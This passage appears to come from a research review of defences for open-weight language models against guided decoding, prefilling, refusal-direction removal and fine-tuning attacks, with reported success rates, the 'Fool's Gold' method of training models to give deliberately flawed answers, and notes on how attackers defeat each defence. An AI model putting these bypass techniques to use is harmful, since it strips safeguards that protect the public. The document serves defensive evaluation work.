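To test deeper refusals, Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat on 256 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time the model learned to refuse at once, and otherwise it learned to refuse after the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. In the second case, the training text is a set of instructions that breaks off mid-sentence into an apology. To preserve the model's other behaviour, the researchers also trained it on harmless requests paired with the answers it already gave.

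| Attack | Harmful responses before | Harmful responses after |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised attack prompts | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Varied decoding settings, same 330 requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied decoding settings, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The last two rows come closest to guided decoding, since the attacker changes only how the software picks tokens. But varying the temperature or the cut-offs makes unlikely tokens more common without favouring harmful ones.

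The protection also weakens as the harmful answer gets longer. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) supplied up to thousands of tokens of a harmful answer and checked whether a refusal phrase appeared in the next 50 tokens. After 500 tokens, a version of Gemma 2 9B with this kind of training refused between 47% and 61% of the time, depending on the set of requests, compared with at most 1.3% for the original model. At that depth, models with recovery training refused about 40% of the time on average. Claude Sonnet 4, a hosted model that Zhang and colleagues regard as strongly trained in this respect, refused less than 25% of the time after only 100 tokens.

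Text that a guide has already steered works much like a supplied opening. If refusals weaken as a harmful answer gets longer, less steering is needed over time, and the guide may eventually be unnecessary. Training on longer examples would probably delay that point, but Zhang and colleagues expect attacks to extend further into the answer as training does. They propose checking for harm at intervals during decoding, but a person running a downloaded model can leave out these checks.

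Recovery training gives little protection against someone who retrains the model. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmful examples still broke the refusals. They also designed a form of fine-tuning that limits how much the first few tokens of a response can change. When Llama 2 was trained this way on 100 harmful examples, its harmful response rate was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. This helps a company that runs fine-tuning for its customers, but someone who has the weights can use ordinary fine-tuning instead.

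### Hardening the model's internal signals

Latent adversarial training searches for changes to the model's internal signals that make a harmful answer more likely, then adjusts the weights so that the model refuses even with those changes in place. It does not rely on examples of particular attacks, and in principle it covers many ways of reaching a harmful answer, including some that the developer has not thought of.

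Latent adversarial training has the best result so far against a guided search. Lin and colleagues ran their search tool, Boa, on a model trained this way and found no harmful responses to their 128 prompts under default decoding settings. With top-k sampling at k = 5, the kind of setting that made the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B vulnerable, Boa found harmful responses to three prompts (2.34%). They conclude that the defence works at different depths of the response.

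The result is promising, but a determined attacker might do better than Boa. When Boa samples continuations to evaluate a branch, it gives all eligible tokens an equal chance for the first 20 tokens and then follows the model's own probabilities. Lin and colleagues chose this design because earlier research had found refusals to be shallow, so it suits ordinary models better than hardened ones. A strong guide can also produce text that Boa's probability threshold rules out.

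The sample is also small, so finding nothing in 128 prompts is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to 2.3% on similar prompts. Lin and colleagues don't report a comparable result for the model before hardening, so some of its resistance may have come from earlier training.

Resistance to this search did not carry over to fine-tuning. Hossain and colleagues used tampering to make defended models harmful, including a Llama 3 8B with latent adversarial training.

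### Making harmful answers less likely

Gradient ascent reverses the usual training step, adjusting the weights to make an example less probable instead of more. Zhao and colleagues applied 100 such steps to Llama 2 13B Chat, using 200 harmful questions with answers, and then repeated their weak-to-strong attack.

The defence lowered the attack's success rate by 5 to 10 percentage points according to the paper's results section, but by 20% according to its introduction. The attack had succeeded about 99% of the time, so even a 10-point drop leaves it working on roughly nine requests in ten. The defence worked better against an attack that only varies the decoding settings, lowering its success rate by 20 to 40 points.

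The arithmetic of log-ratio guidance helps explain the difference. Suppose the odds of a harmful opening are 1 to 100 and the guide multiplies them by 10,000, making them 100 to 1. If the defence first cuts the original odds by a factor of ten, the guide still multiplies them by 10,000, because the developer hardened only the large model and not the two small models that supply the ratio. The guided odds are then 10 to 1. Under random sampling without the guide, the same defence makes harmful openings about ten times rarer.

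The refusal-phrase test behind these success rates may hide some of the benefit, because it would still count vague or incoherent answers as successes.

More steps of gradient ascent would lower the probabilities further, but the process has no natural stopping point. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) warn in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that increasing this kind of loss without limit can make training unstable.

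### Safeguards against fine-tuning

Tamirisa and colleagues designed TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, to keep a safeguard in place while an attacker fine-tunes the model. The developer starts with a model that already has some safeguard, such as refusal training. At each training step, the software makes a copy, fine-tunes it on harmful data as an attacker would, and measures how unsafe the copy has become. It then changes the original weights in the direction that would have made the attacked copy safer. In simplified form, training minimises

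λ₁ · E[ L_safety(attack(θ)) ] + λ₂ · L_ability(θ)

θ is the model's weights, E is the average over simulated attacks, and the two λs set how much each loss counts. L_safety is high when the attacked copy is unsafe, and L_ability is high when the unattacked model does badly on harmless text.

An early version of TAR, meant to block dangerous knowledge, stopped the simulated attack for only a few steps before it quickly recovered. A different choice of L_safety fixed this. Tamirisa and colleagues then tested TAR against up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning, some lasting hundreds of steps. They state that they considered only attackers who fine-tune the model, not those who use attack prompts.

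SEAM trains a model so that harmful fine-tuning damages it. As Kuo and colleagues describe it, the method trains the model so that two gradients point in opposite directions. One gives the weight changes that make harmful answers more likely, and the other gives those that improve ordinary answers. An attacker who follows the first gradient then makes the model worse at everything else. SEAM also lowers the probability of harmful answers directly and trains the model to refuse.

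Guided decoding doesn't update the model's weights, so it doesn't trigger the damage that SEAM prepares. SEAM's only remaining defences are the lower probability of harmful answers and the extra refusal training. TAR has a similar gap, because it optimises how the model behaves after someone changes the weights.

Kuo and colleagues showed that attacks without fine-tuning can get past both defences. They trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B with SEAM and TAR, then attacked them using one fixed opening and by removing the refusal direction. The table shows the share of harmful responses. The first three columns of results use requests from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset.

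| Model | No attack | Fixed opening | Refusal direction removed | Same, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 13% | 20% | 85% | 97% |
| SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% | 96% |
| TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% | 62% |

The last two columns again give the best of 96 edits for each request. With a single edit chosen in advance, TAR's rate on BeaverTails fell to 6%, while SEAM's stayed at 58%.

TAR looks much stronger than SEAM here, but its results are inconsistent. In another experiment by Kuo and colleagues, also on Llama 3.1 8B and BeaverTails, removing the refusal direction succeeded against TAR 83% of the time. Their tables also list both 33% and 77% for what should be the same attack on TAR with a third set of requests.

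Kuo and colleagues propose abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which applies TAR's approach to a different attack. At each training step, ART finds the refusal direction in every layer and removes it from the layer where doing so makes harmful answers most likely. It then computes a change that would make those answers less likely in the edited model and applies that change to the original model.

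On Gemma 3 1B, ART cut the success rate of refusal-direction removal from 93% to 49%. On Llama 3.1 8B, it cut the rate from 99% to 65% but did not protect against fine-tuning. Combining ART with TAR cut the rate from 99% to 67% for refusal-direction removal and from 77% to 43% for fine-tuning. Each defence mainly worked against the attack that its training had simulated, so there is little reason to expect either to stop guided decoding.

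### What the defences cost

A defence can appear safe because it makes the model refuse too much or answer badly. The table shows the changes researchers measured before any attack.

| Defence and model | Ability, before and after | Harmless requests refused, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery training, Llama 2 7B Chat | Win rate against an older model: 51.8%, 49.5% | – |
| Recovery training, Gemma 2 9B | – | 14.0%, 12.8% |
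| Gradient ascent, Llama 2 13B Chat | Grade-school mathematics: 32.2%, 31.5% | – |
| SEAM, Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU: 68.0%, 63.0% | 0.1%, 2.6% |
| TAR, Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU: 68.0%, 47.4% | 0.1%, 2.4% |
| ART, Gemma 3 1B | Overlap with reference answers: 25.8, 24.9 | 0.0%, 11.0% |

The refusal rates for Gemma 2 come from XSTest, which includes harmless requests worded like dangerous ones. The other rates come from everyday instructions, so the two are not comparable. ART's effect depended on which method the developer combined it with. On Gemma 3 1B, adding it to SEAM raised wrongful refusals from 3% to 9%, while adding it to TAR lowered them from 13.5% to 5%.

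Recovery training and gradient ascent reduce a model's general capability only slightly, but TAR reduces it enough that most developers would be put off. Hossain and colleagues tested a Llama 3 8B model released by TAR's creators and found that it scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the ordinary model. Eight percentage points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. TAR did lower the model's worst score for harmful compliance after tampering, by 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1.

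Two other defences in the study, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut the MMLU-Pro scores of Llama 3 8B models to between 7% and 9%, about what guessing would achieve. Fine-tuning attacks still brought the models' average harm scores to at least 0.70.

Latent adversarial training gave the best result against guided search. Lin and colleagues report how well the model trained this way resisted their search but not how well it handled harmless requests, so it is unclear how much, if at all, the training hurt its performance on them.

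### Which defences have faced a guide?

These studies tested only two defences against guided decoding, latent adversarial training and gradient ascent. Latent adversarial training did well against Boa's search, which excluded very unlikely responses, while gradient ascent did poorly against weak-to-strong guidance, which could promote very unlikely tokens. Because the attacks were so different, the results don't show which defence is better. Running both attacks on both models would be a simple way to find out.

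The studies of recovery training, TAR, SEAM and ART did not test hardened models against guided decoding, including jailbreak value decoding.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 workshop paper, argues that tests of open-weight safeguards focus too much on retraining. It reports two kinds of attack, one combining a malicious system prompt with prefilling and the other suppressing the refusal signal. The targets were a 1.7-billion-parameter model with safety built into its pretraining, a 1-billion-parameter Llama with a self-destructive safeguard, and Qwen3.5 9B. Rates of harmful responses rose substantially. The paper calls on developers to test safeguards against changes to prompts, internal signals and weights before release. Decoding belongs on that list too, because a guide can leave all three unchanged.

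### What a fair test before release would include

TamperBench, by Hossain and colleagues, is a good model for such a test. It searches over many configurations, with a limit on how much ability the model can lose, and is much harder to pass than a test with one fixed configuration. It also makes results comparable across defences, whose creators have usually chosen their own attacks and measures.

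A test for guided decoding could use the same procedure, with guidance strength as one of the settings. It should cover the default decoding settings, top-k sampling, repeated sampling, supplied openings of several lengths, and guidance from both a log-ratio and a trained scorer, because a defence may stop one of these methods and not another, as gradient ascent did. The test should also compare each guided attack with an unguided one that uses the same amount of computation.

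The limit on lost ability needs adjustment because a guide may garble harmful answers while leaving harmless ones untouched. Accuracy on ordinary questions would not reveal this damage. Testers could instead adapt the mathematics test that Lu and colleagues used, applying the defence to the trained refusals and then checking the guided answers. They should also run the guide alone for comparison.

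Tests should use guides adapted to the defence. A scorer trained on an ordinary model's answers may do badly on a hardened model simply because the answers look different, and a real attacker could train a new scorer. Hossain and colleagues showed that a weak attack can make a defence look stronger than it is. They tuned a defence called Booster against a mild form of fine-tuning, with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data. On Qwen3 8B, Booster cut the harm score after that attack from 0.56 to 0.07. But against full-strength fine-tuning, the score was at least 0.82 for every version of the defence they tried.

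People other than the defence's creators should run the test. Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Casper and colleagues, which found that researchers often report defences that resist thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but outside testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred at most.

Testers can't try every possible guide, but attacks on the weights might help them estimate the risk from those they miss. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared five kinds of prompt attack with six kinds of tampering. The success of tampering predicted the success of held-out prompt attacks and tended to overestimate it, which is safer for a developer than underestimating it. It is still an open question whether tampering also predicts the success of guided decoding.

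The test also needs more than one judge. While developing Boa, Lin and colleagues tried different judges on Llama 2 7B and found harmful responses to 35% of prompts with a word filter, 53% with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 70% with a 3-billion-parameter one. They chose the judge that gave the highest rate, but a judge can also produce a high rate by counting harmless responses as harmful. Hossain and colleagues found that increases in their main harm score correlated at only 0.54 to 0.71 with increases on three other safety tests.

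The judge that steers a search should not be the only one to score its results. A second automatic judge and human reviewers checking a sample of the answers would catch many of its mistakes. The sample should include responses that the judges marked as safe, since a defence could otherwise appear to work because the judges missed harmful answers in unusual wording.

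## Does keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model work better?

Kuo and colleagues concluded from their attacks on TAR and SEAM that hardening a model's refusals leaves its knowledge in place. A developer can instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, so that an attacker who bypasses the refusals gets only guesses.

### Missing facts and missing willingness

Guided decoding selects among the answers a model could already give, but it doesn't add knowledge to the model. Suppose a procedure depends on ten facts, each with four plausible candidates, and a model that has learned the subject picks the right candidate 90% of the time. Once a guide has suppressed its refusals, that model gets all ten right in about 35% of attempts. A model that hasn't learned the subject and picks at random gets all ten right about once in a million attempts.

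A guide that only recognises compliance can't tell which of those million versions is correct.

Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model can only prevent harms that depend on that knowledge. Any model that writes fluent English can write a threatening letter unless it refuses. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this explains why filtering training data has worked in some studies and failed in others. Precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of the training documents, which a developer can remove. Toxic language and compliance with harmful requests don't require precise knowledge, so there is no comparable set of documents to remove.

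### Filtering the pretraining data

O'Brien and colleagues tested filtering on biology. They measured knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on topics related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in themselves.

A language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 papers on the target topics, and 6,178 of those terms formed the filter's blocklist. The filter flagged any training document that contained at least two of them, which was about 8% of the pretraining documents. The strong filter removed every flagged document. The weak filter did the same for most of the training, but for the last 50 billion tokens it kept the flagged documents that a small classifier labelled harmless. Every version of the filter added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

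The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, on 550 billion tokens each, with and without filtering.

A model can score 46% on the original WMDP-Bio test by always choosing the longest option, so O'Brien and colleagues measured what these models knew with two modified versions. In the first, they removed the 405 questions that three other models could all answer from the options alone. In the second, they presented each option separately and counted the one the model gave the highest probability as its answer. Random guessing scores 25% on both versions.

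| Training data | Multiple choice | Options scored separately | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

When the software scored the options separately, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. On multiple choice they scored about ten points above chance, either because the filter missed some knowledge or because the options still contained clues. The filtered models showed no clear loss of general ability. However, even the unfiltered model had fairly little of this knowledge. By comparison, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scores 64.6% on the same multiple-choice questions.

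The filtered models also resisted retraining. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about the topics the filter was meant to exclude. They estimate that the models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining.

They acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very many, since anyone who can run a hundred can also run thousands. They expect good training data to be harder to get. Creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material could be harder to collect.

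Deleting whole documents also throws away harmless text, and a model can still learn from a short passage in an otherwise harmless document. GPT-2 picked up some basic French from phrases quoted in its English training documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) therefore tests filtering individual tokens, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject.

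Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computation. For document filtering, the fraction was about one 30th. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as models got larger. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored around chance, and they did not do noticeably worse in other subjects.

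Rathi and Radford found that models trained with token filtering learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did. For medicine, this contradicts the worry that a model may need to know about a subject to recognise what it should refuse.

### Why suppressed knowledge comes back

Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge after pretraining, which takes much less compute than training a new model. A common method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), pushes the model's internal signals for the unwanted subject towards a random pattern, while keeping its signals for other text the same. Circuit breaking is similar, but pushes the signals away from their original pattern.

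Both methods change how the model processes a subject, but the facts can remain in the weights. O'Brien and colleagues showed this by fine-tuning their models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, and the models' scores on the biology questions recovered. WikiText is unrelated to those questions and could hardly have taught the answers, so the models must have kept the knowledge. The same fine-tuning did not raise the scores of the filtered models.

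Rathi and Radford argue that pretraining does not organise a model in a way that lets later training cut out one capability. If unlearning goes even slightly wrong, some of the knowledge remains usable, and further training can then restore access to the rest.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried suppressing knowledge during pretraining instead. They removed the most medical fifth of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they used some of the removed documents for one step of gradient ascent, which made the model worse at predicting medical text. They then measured how much fine-tuning on medical papers each model needed to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model.

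In models with about a billion parameters, the protection from filtering out whole documents lasted for only 100,000 tokens. Token filtering increased this to 230,000, adding RMU after document filtering increased it to 150,000, and suppression during pretraining increased it to 2.09 million. The last figure is about 20 times the figure for document filtering alone, but only 0.01% of the amount of text used in pretraining.

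Filtering looks much weaker in these results than in O'Brien and colleagues'. Part of the difference probably comes from the studies' different measures. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their vocabulary and style, but to answer a factual question it has to know the fact. Glarou and Jaggi also compared their models with a small unfiltered one, which was easier to match. Even so, their experiment shows that a 7,000-fold slowdown in pretraining doesn't mean fine-tuning needs 7,000 times as much compute.

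### Building refusals into pretraining

Safety pretraining uses the early stages of training to change which requests a model will carry out. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) rated web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and used it to train SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model. They had another model rewrite moderately harmful text to include explanations of its risks. They turned the most harmful text into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request, and into articles explaining why such requests are wrong.

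To measure how well this lasted, they fine-tuned models on grade-school mathematics, which often weakens refusals by accident, and counted harmful responses afterwards.

| Pretraining data | Harmful responses after mathematics fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only text rated 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
| With refusal dialogues as well | 25.1% |
| With moral education as well | 20.0% |

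Training only on the safest text made the model worse. Maini and colleagues explain that a model that has never seen harmful material doesn't learn how to respond to it. This fits the distinction between knowing dangerous facts and being willing to help, because these tests mostly measure whether the model complies, and a model can comply without knowing much.

O'Brien and colleagues found the same weakness when they retested a model that Maini's team had trained on filtered data. It was only slightly harder to fine-tune into harmful behaviour than the unfiltered version, and much easier to manipulate with a series of examples in the prompt.

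Maini and colleagues reduced harmful responses further, to about 8%, by inserting a warning token into harmful passages during pretraining. The model learns to predict this token when text is becoming harmful. Their decoding method, SafeBeam, looks one token ahead, discards the half of the candidates most likely to lead to the warning token, and keeps the most probable of the rest.

SafeBeam is a form of guided decoding in which the model scores its own output. As with other decoding safeguards, anyone who runs SafeLM can switch SafeBeam off or, in principle, reverse it to favour text that makes the warning more likely.

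SafeLM was also the safety-pretrained model in *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, whose attacks substantially increased harmful responses without any retraining. Moving refusal training to an earlier stage made refusal more durable under harmless fine-tuning, but an attacker can still change the model's willingness to comply.

### Giving false answers after an attack

A developer who can't remove knowledge might try to make the model's answers unreliable. O'Brien and colleagues added biology papers altered to contain many errors to their filtered training data. This gave no clear improvement over filtering alone, and the models' scores rose on some tests. The researchers suspect that text about biology, even when false, helped the models exploit clues in the questions.

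*Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) describes a more targeted method, in which the model gives false answers only after someone has removed its refusals. The method simulates refusal-direction removal during training and teaches the model, in that state, to answer harmful requests with a convincing procedure that contains a critical error. It also trains the unaltered model to keep refusing harmful requests and to answer ordinary ones as before.

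A harmless experiment shows that training can tie behaviour to an attack in this way. Russinovich trained Qwen3-14B to produce a fixed marker phrase under simulated refusal removal. The phrase appeared in 0.55% of responses before a real attack and 99.98% after it. With ordinary training, it appeared in 78.31% of responses before the attack and 0.14% after it.

The main tests covered eight open-weight models and requests about chemical and biological hazards. Russinovich ran a new attack on each defended model to remove its refusals. A judge model then checked the critical elements of each answer and marked it as fatally flawed if the procedure would fail as written. Seven models met the targets Russinovich had set beforehand. Depending on the model, 51% to 90% of their answers were fatally flawed, 27 to 84 percentage points more than for the same model without the defence.

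The size of the effect is uncertain because the automated judge made mistakes. When Russinovich adjusted the results using a human expert's ratings, the estimated improvement from the defence fell by roughly half, though it remained positive for the audited models that had met the targets.

False instructions can also be dangerous. Potential new hazards appeared in 6.9% of the defended models' answers, compared with 1.3% of naturally flawed answers from undefended models. An innocent person who downloads a modified copy might trust a confident answer that the original developer had trained the model to get wrong. Russinovich has not released any of the defended models.

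### How an attacker might tell

An attacker who suspects deception can ask the same question many times and compare the answers. If the true value keeps coming up while the false values vary, a majority vote on each element will recover the true value. Russinovich tested this with 64 answers to each of 24 requests.

| Defended model | Flawed answers, no defence | Flawed answers, with defence | Requests with a complete procedure rebuilt |
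|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 18.6% | 89.9% | 2 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.8% | 85.7% | 6 of 24 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 13.0% | 50.8% | 15 of 24 |

Voting defeated the defence on most requests for Qwen3.5-27B. It worked badly on Qwen3-14B, which often repeated the same false value. In a wider test of 74 requests on that model, the vote was decisive enough for an attacker to accept 15 procedures, ten of which contained an error.

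Outside knowledge helps an attacker more than repetition does. When an attacker could check every value Qwen3-14B proposed but not supply missing ones, the share of requests with a fully correct procedure rose from about 4% to 42%. Fine-tuning on 100 answers from an uncensored model in a different family lowered the share of flawed answers from 83% to 30%. When Russinovich used false versions of those answers, the share was 87%, so the improvement depended on the information in the training data.

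The deception also shows in the model's internal signals. With enough labelled examples, a simple detector reading those signals could rank a flawed answer as more suspect than a sound one about 97% of the time, compared with about 93% for a classifier that read only the text. Such a detector can reject bad answers, but it can't supply a value that the model never gives correctly.

The defence fails completely if the developer has already published an undefended version of the same model, because an attacker can use that instead.

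### What missing knowledge can't prevent

Filtering keeps facts out of a model, but a user can supply them in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions from the abstracts of scientific papers. When the relevant abstract was in the prompt, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking made them much less able to use the abstract, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who also fine-tuned the model.

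A downloaded model with a search tool can find such passages by itself. O'Brien and colleagues argue that the model then adds little, since the person could have searched without it. Their argument is convincing for facts that are easy to look up, but less so when the difficult part is finding and combining facts from dozens of papers. A guide trained on the subject can also supply missing facts, one token at a time, but the answer is then limited by what the guide has learned.

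Much knowledge has both good and harmful uses. The blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* includes "inactivated vaccine" and "memory B cells", terms that matter to any medical student. In one test, the blocklist caught 98% of the target documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were targets. The large general tests may not show what a biologist would lose. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, every method that weakened medical knowledge also hurt performance on biology questions more than on other subjects.

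Computer security is an even harder case, because the ability to find flaws in a program helps people repair it as well as attack it. Removing everything that contributes to this ability would remove much of what makes a model good at programming.

A strong model might also work out a missing fact from related facts it learned. GPT-2's French shows that a model can learn something from very little text, but reasoning could produce a conclusion that appears nowhere in the training data. The filtering studies can't establish how serious this is, because their largest models have 6.9 billion parameters and no training in long reasoning, while Kimi K3, an open-weight model from 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Rathi and Radford found that filtering becomes more effective as models get larger, which is encouraging, but they tested this only up to 1.8 billion parameters.

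### Have these defences faced a guide?

The studies of filtering, unlearning during or after pretraining, and safety pretraining did not test their models against reward-guided decoding. O'Brien and colleagues came closest by attacking the models' internal signals. The attacks raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores surprisingly far but failed when the software scored each option separately, which suggests that they helped with test-taking more than with biology.

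Russinovich's tests on Qwen3-14B are closer to guided decoding. In one, a helper model chose the best of four answers from the model after its refusals had been removed, much like best-of-N. No selection method without access to the correct answers found an answer free of fatal flaws for more than 18% of requests. Perfect selection would have reached at most 27%, because most sets of four contained no such answer.

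Another test used reinforcement learning to reward compliance, with a KL penalty, the same objective as in guided decoding. The model stopped refusing, but more than half of its answers were fatally flawed, compared with less than a tenth for an undefended model after the same training. The judge that supplied the reward couldn't distinguish true answers from convincing false ones, so the reward didn't favour true answers.

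Attack prompts gave the opposite result. They got past the defended model's refusals without altering its weights, and only 18.6% of the answers were flawed, about the same as without the defence. Russinovich designed the defence to give false answers only after someone has tampered with the model. Guided decoding also leaves the weights unchanged, so it may draw out true answers too. But the reinforcement learning result shows that rewarding compliance can favour false answers. Only a direct test of guided decoding on a defended model can show which effect is stronger.

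Filtering would be easier to test, because O'Brien and colleagues have published both their filtered and unfiltered models. Researchers could steer both with the same guide and compare their answers to the biology questions. If filtering has kept the biology knowledge out of the model, a guide without that knowledge should leave the filtered model's score near chance.

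## What can be protected outside the weights?

Filtering the training data changes the weights, so its effects are present in every downloaded copy of the model. Other protections lie in the software that runs a model or in a developer's decision about which models to publish, and their value depends on who controls the decoding.

### Safety-aware decoding on a provider's server

A provider that runs a model for its customers can steer the output towards refusals. An early method came from Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *SafeDecoding*. They noticed that when an attack prompt makes "Sure" the most likely first word, words such as "Sorry" are still among the top candidates. They fine-tuned a copy of the model, called the expert, on its own refusals of 36 harmful requests, then scored each token by

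score(y_t) = p(y_t) + α · ( p_expert(y_t) − p(y_t) )

With α = 0 the software uses the original model's probabilities, and with α = 1 it uses the expert's. Larger values exaggerate the difference between the two. Suppose the original model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.70 and "Sorry" 0.05, while the expert gives them 0.45 and 0.35. With α = 3, the value used in the experiments, "Sure" scores −0.05 and "Sorry" scores 0.95. The software therefore picks "Sorry", even though the expert gives "Sure" the higher probability.

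SafeDecoding chooses only from tokens that both models rank highly, and it guides only the first two tokens of a response. On Vicuna 7B, it cut the success rate of optimised attack prompts from 100% to 4%, counting an attack as successful if the response contained no refusal phrases. The average harm rating GPT-4 gave the responses fell from 4.7 to 1.12 out of 5.

Guiding only the opening of an answer, as SafeDecoding does, is fast but doesn't help once the opening has passed. In *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025) supplied Llama 2 7B Chat with the first ten tokens of a harmful answer. The model continued harmfully 33.0% of the time without SafeDecoding and 33.9% with it.

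Their own method guides the whole response with a 1.1-billion-parameter model trained to stop partway through a harmful answer. It uses speculative sampling, a common way to speed up generation in which the small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in a single run. The share of drafted tokens accepted also serves as a warning signal. While the share is high, the software mostly chooses from tokens that both models rate as likely. When it drops, the software chooses from tokens that either model rates as likely, so it can choose a refusal even if the large model gives that refusal little probability.

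This cut Llama 2 7B's harmful responses to 3.6% with ten supplied tokens, and from 34.6% to 9.7% with 40 tokens. The weak helper also lowered Llama 2 13B's accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 32.3% to 26.5%.

A further difficulty is that harmless requests can look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a process in Linux. Tan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Inference Time Alignment with Sequence-level Risk Accumulation*, introduced a method called SEAT that avoids refusing because of a single alarming word. A reward model gives each candidate token v a safety score s(v) between 0 and 1, and the software keeps a moving average of the risk:

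U_t = Σ_v p(v) · (1 − s(v))

R_t = ρ · R_(t−1) + (1 − ρ) · U_t

With ρ = 0.8, one step of maximum risk after a harmless start raises the average to only 0.2, while five in a row raise it to 0.67. The software writes four responses in parallel and returns the safest, refusing only if all four look too risky. Without the averaging and the comparison between responses, Vicuna's refusal rate on the harmless requests in XSTest rose from 3% to 93%.

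*TrajGuard* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) monitors the model's internal signals instead of scoring tokens. It used 8,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful instructions to map which signals go with each kind. If the signals stay on the harmful side for three tokens in a row, the software pauses and prompts the model to judge whether the text is harmful. Interruptions usually came after 18 to 33 tokens, but took about 86 for one role-play attack. A service that displays text as the model writes it would already have shown those tokens.

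| Defence and model | Attack | Success, before and after | XSTest refusals, before and after | Change in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDecoding, Vicuna 7B | Optimised prompts | 100%, 4% | –, 62% | +7% per token |
| Speculative method, Llama 2 7B | Ten tokens supplied | 33.0%, 3.6% | 20.0%, 20.8% | −11% per token |
| SEAT, Vicuna 7B | Optimised prompts | –, 2% | –, 3% | +25% per response |
| TrajGuard, Vicuna 7B | Average of 12 attacks | 75%, 5% | 37.0%, 38.5% | +5.2 milliseconds per token |

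The refusal figures can't be compared across studies. SafeDecoding's 62% comes from Tan and colleagues, who reported 3% for their own method, SEAT, on Vicuna. In the TrajGuard tests, Vicuna refused 37% of such requests without any defence. SEAT has no obvious way to remove refusals, so the two teams probably counted them differently or used different versions of Vicuna.

The time figures also depend on the type of request and the baseline. SEAT added 25% to the time for a mix of requests, but 38% for harmless requests alone. The speculative method was faster than ordinary generation, but a provider that already uses speculative sampling would gain less.

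These tests mostly used models from 2023 and 2024 and attack prompts not designed to beat the defence. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could learn to exploit SEAT's fixed thresholds. The TrajGuard paper concedes that someone with full access to the model and the defence might keep the internal signals out of the harmful region. A customer who receives only text can also keep trying until an attempt succeeds, though the provider can see the attempts in its logs.

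### The same software on a user's machine

Someone who runs a downloaded model can leave out all of these safeguards, just as they can leave out InferenceGuard. AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* still recommends releasing safeguards alongside a model, because they can protect against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, and because other developers can build them into products.

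The mathematics doesn't favour the defender either. The survey by Wang and colleagues gives a general form for methods that contrast two models:

P(y_t) = softmax( z⁺ + α · (z⁺ − z⁻) )

Here z⁺ stands for the logits of the model the operator wants to imitate, and z⁻ for the logits of the model they want to move away from. A provider can use a cautious model for z⁺, and an attacker can use one that never refuses. SafeDecoding works with probabilities instead of logits, but it is just as easy to reverse.

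The provider has the harder job, though, because its guide runs on every request, so wrong refusals and delays matter. An attacker can use a guide on one request, wait as long as necessary and throw away the garbled answers.

A provider can protect a hosted model with an expert model or scorer that it keeps private. A developer that wants to protect people who run the model themselves has to publish the expert model or scorer, which also makes it available to attackers.

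### Limiting token probabilities

Hosted services can also withhold the next-token scores that token-by-token guidance needs. This protects trade secrets as well. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta showed in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) that a model's outputs can reveal the width of its internal layers. They put the cost of learning non-public details about GPT-3.5 Turbo at under $1,000.

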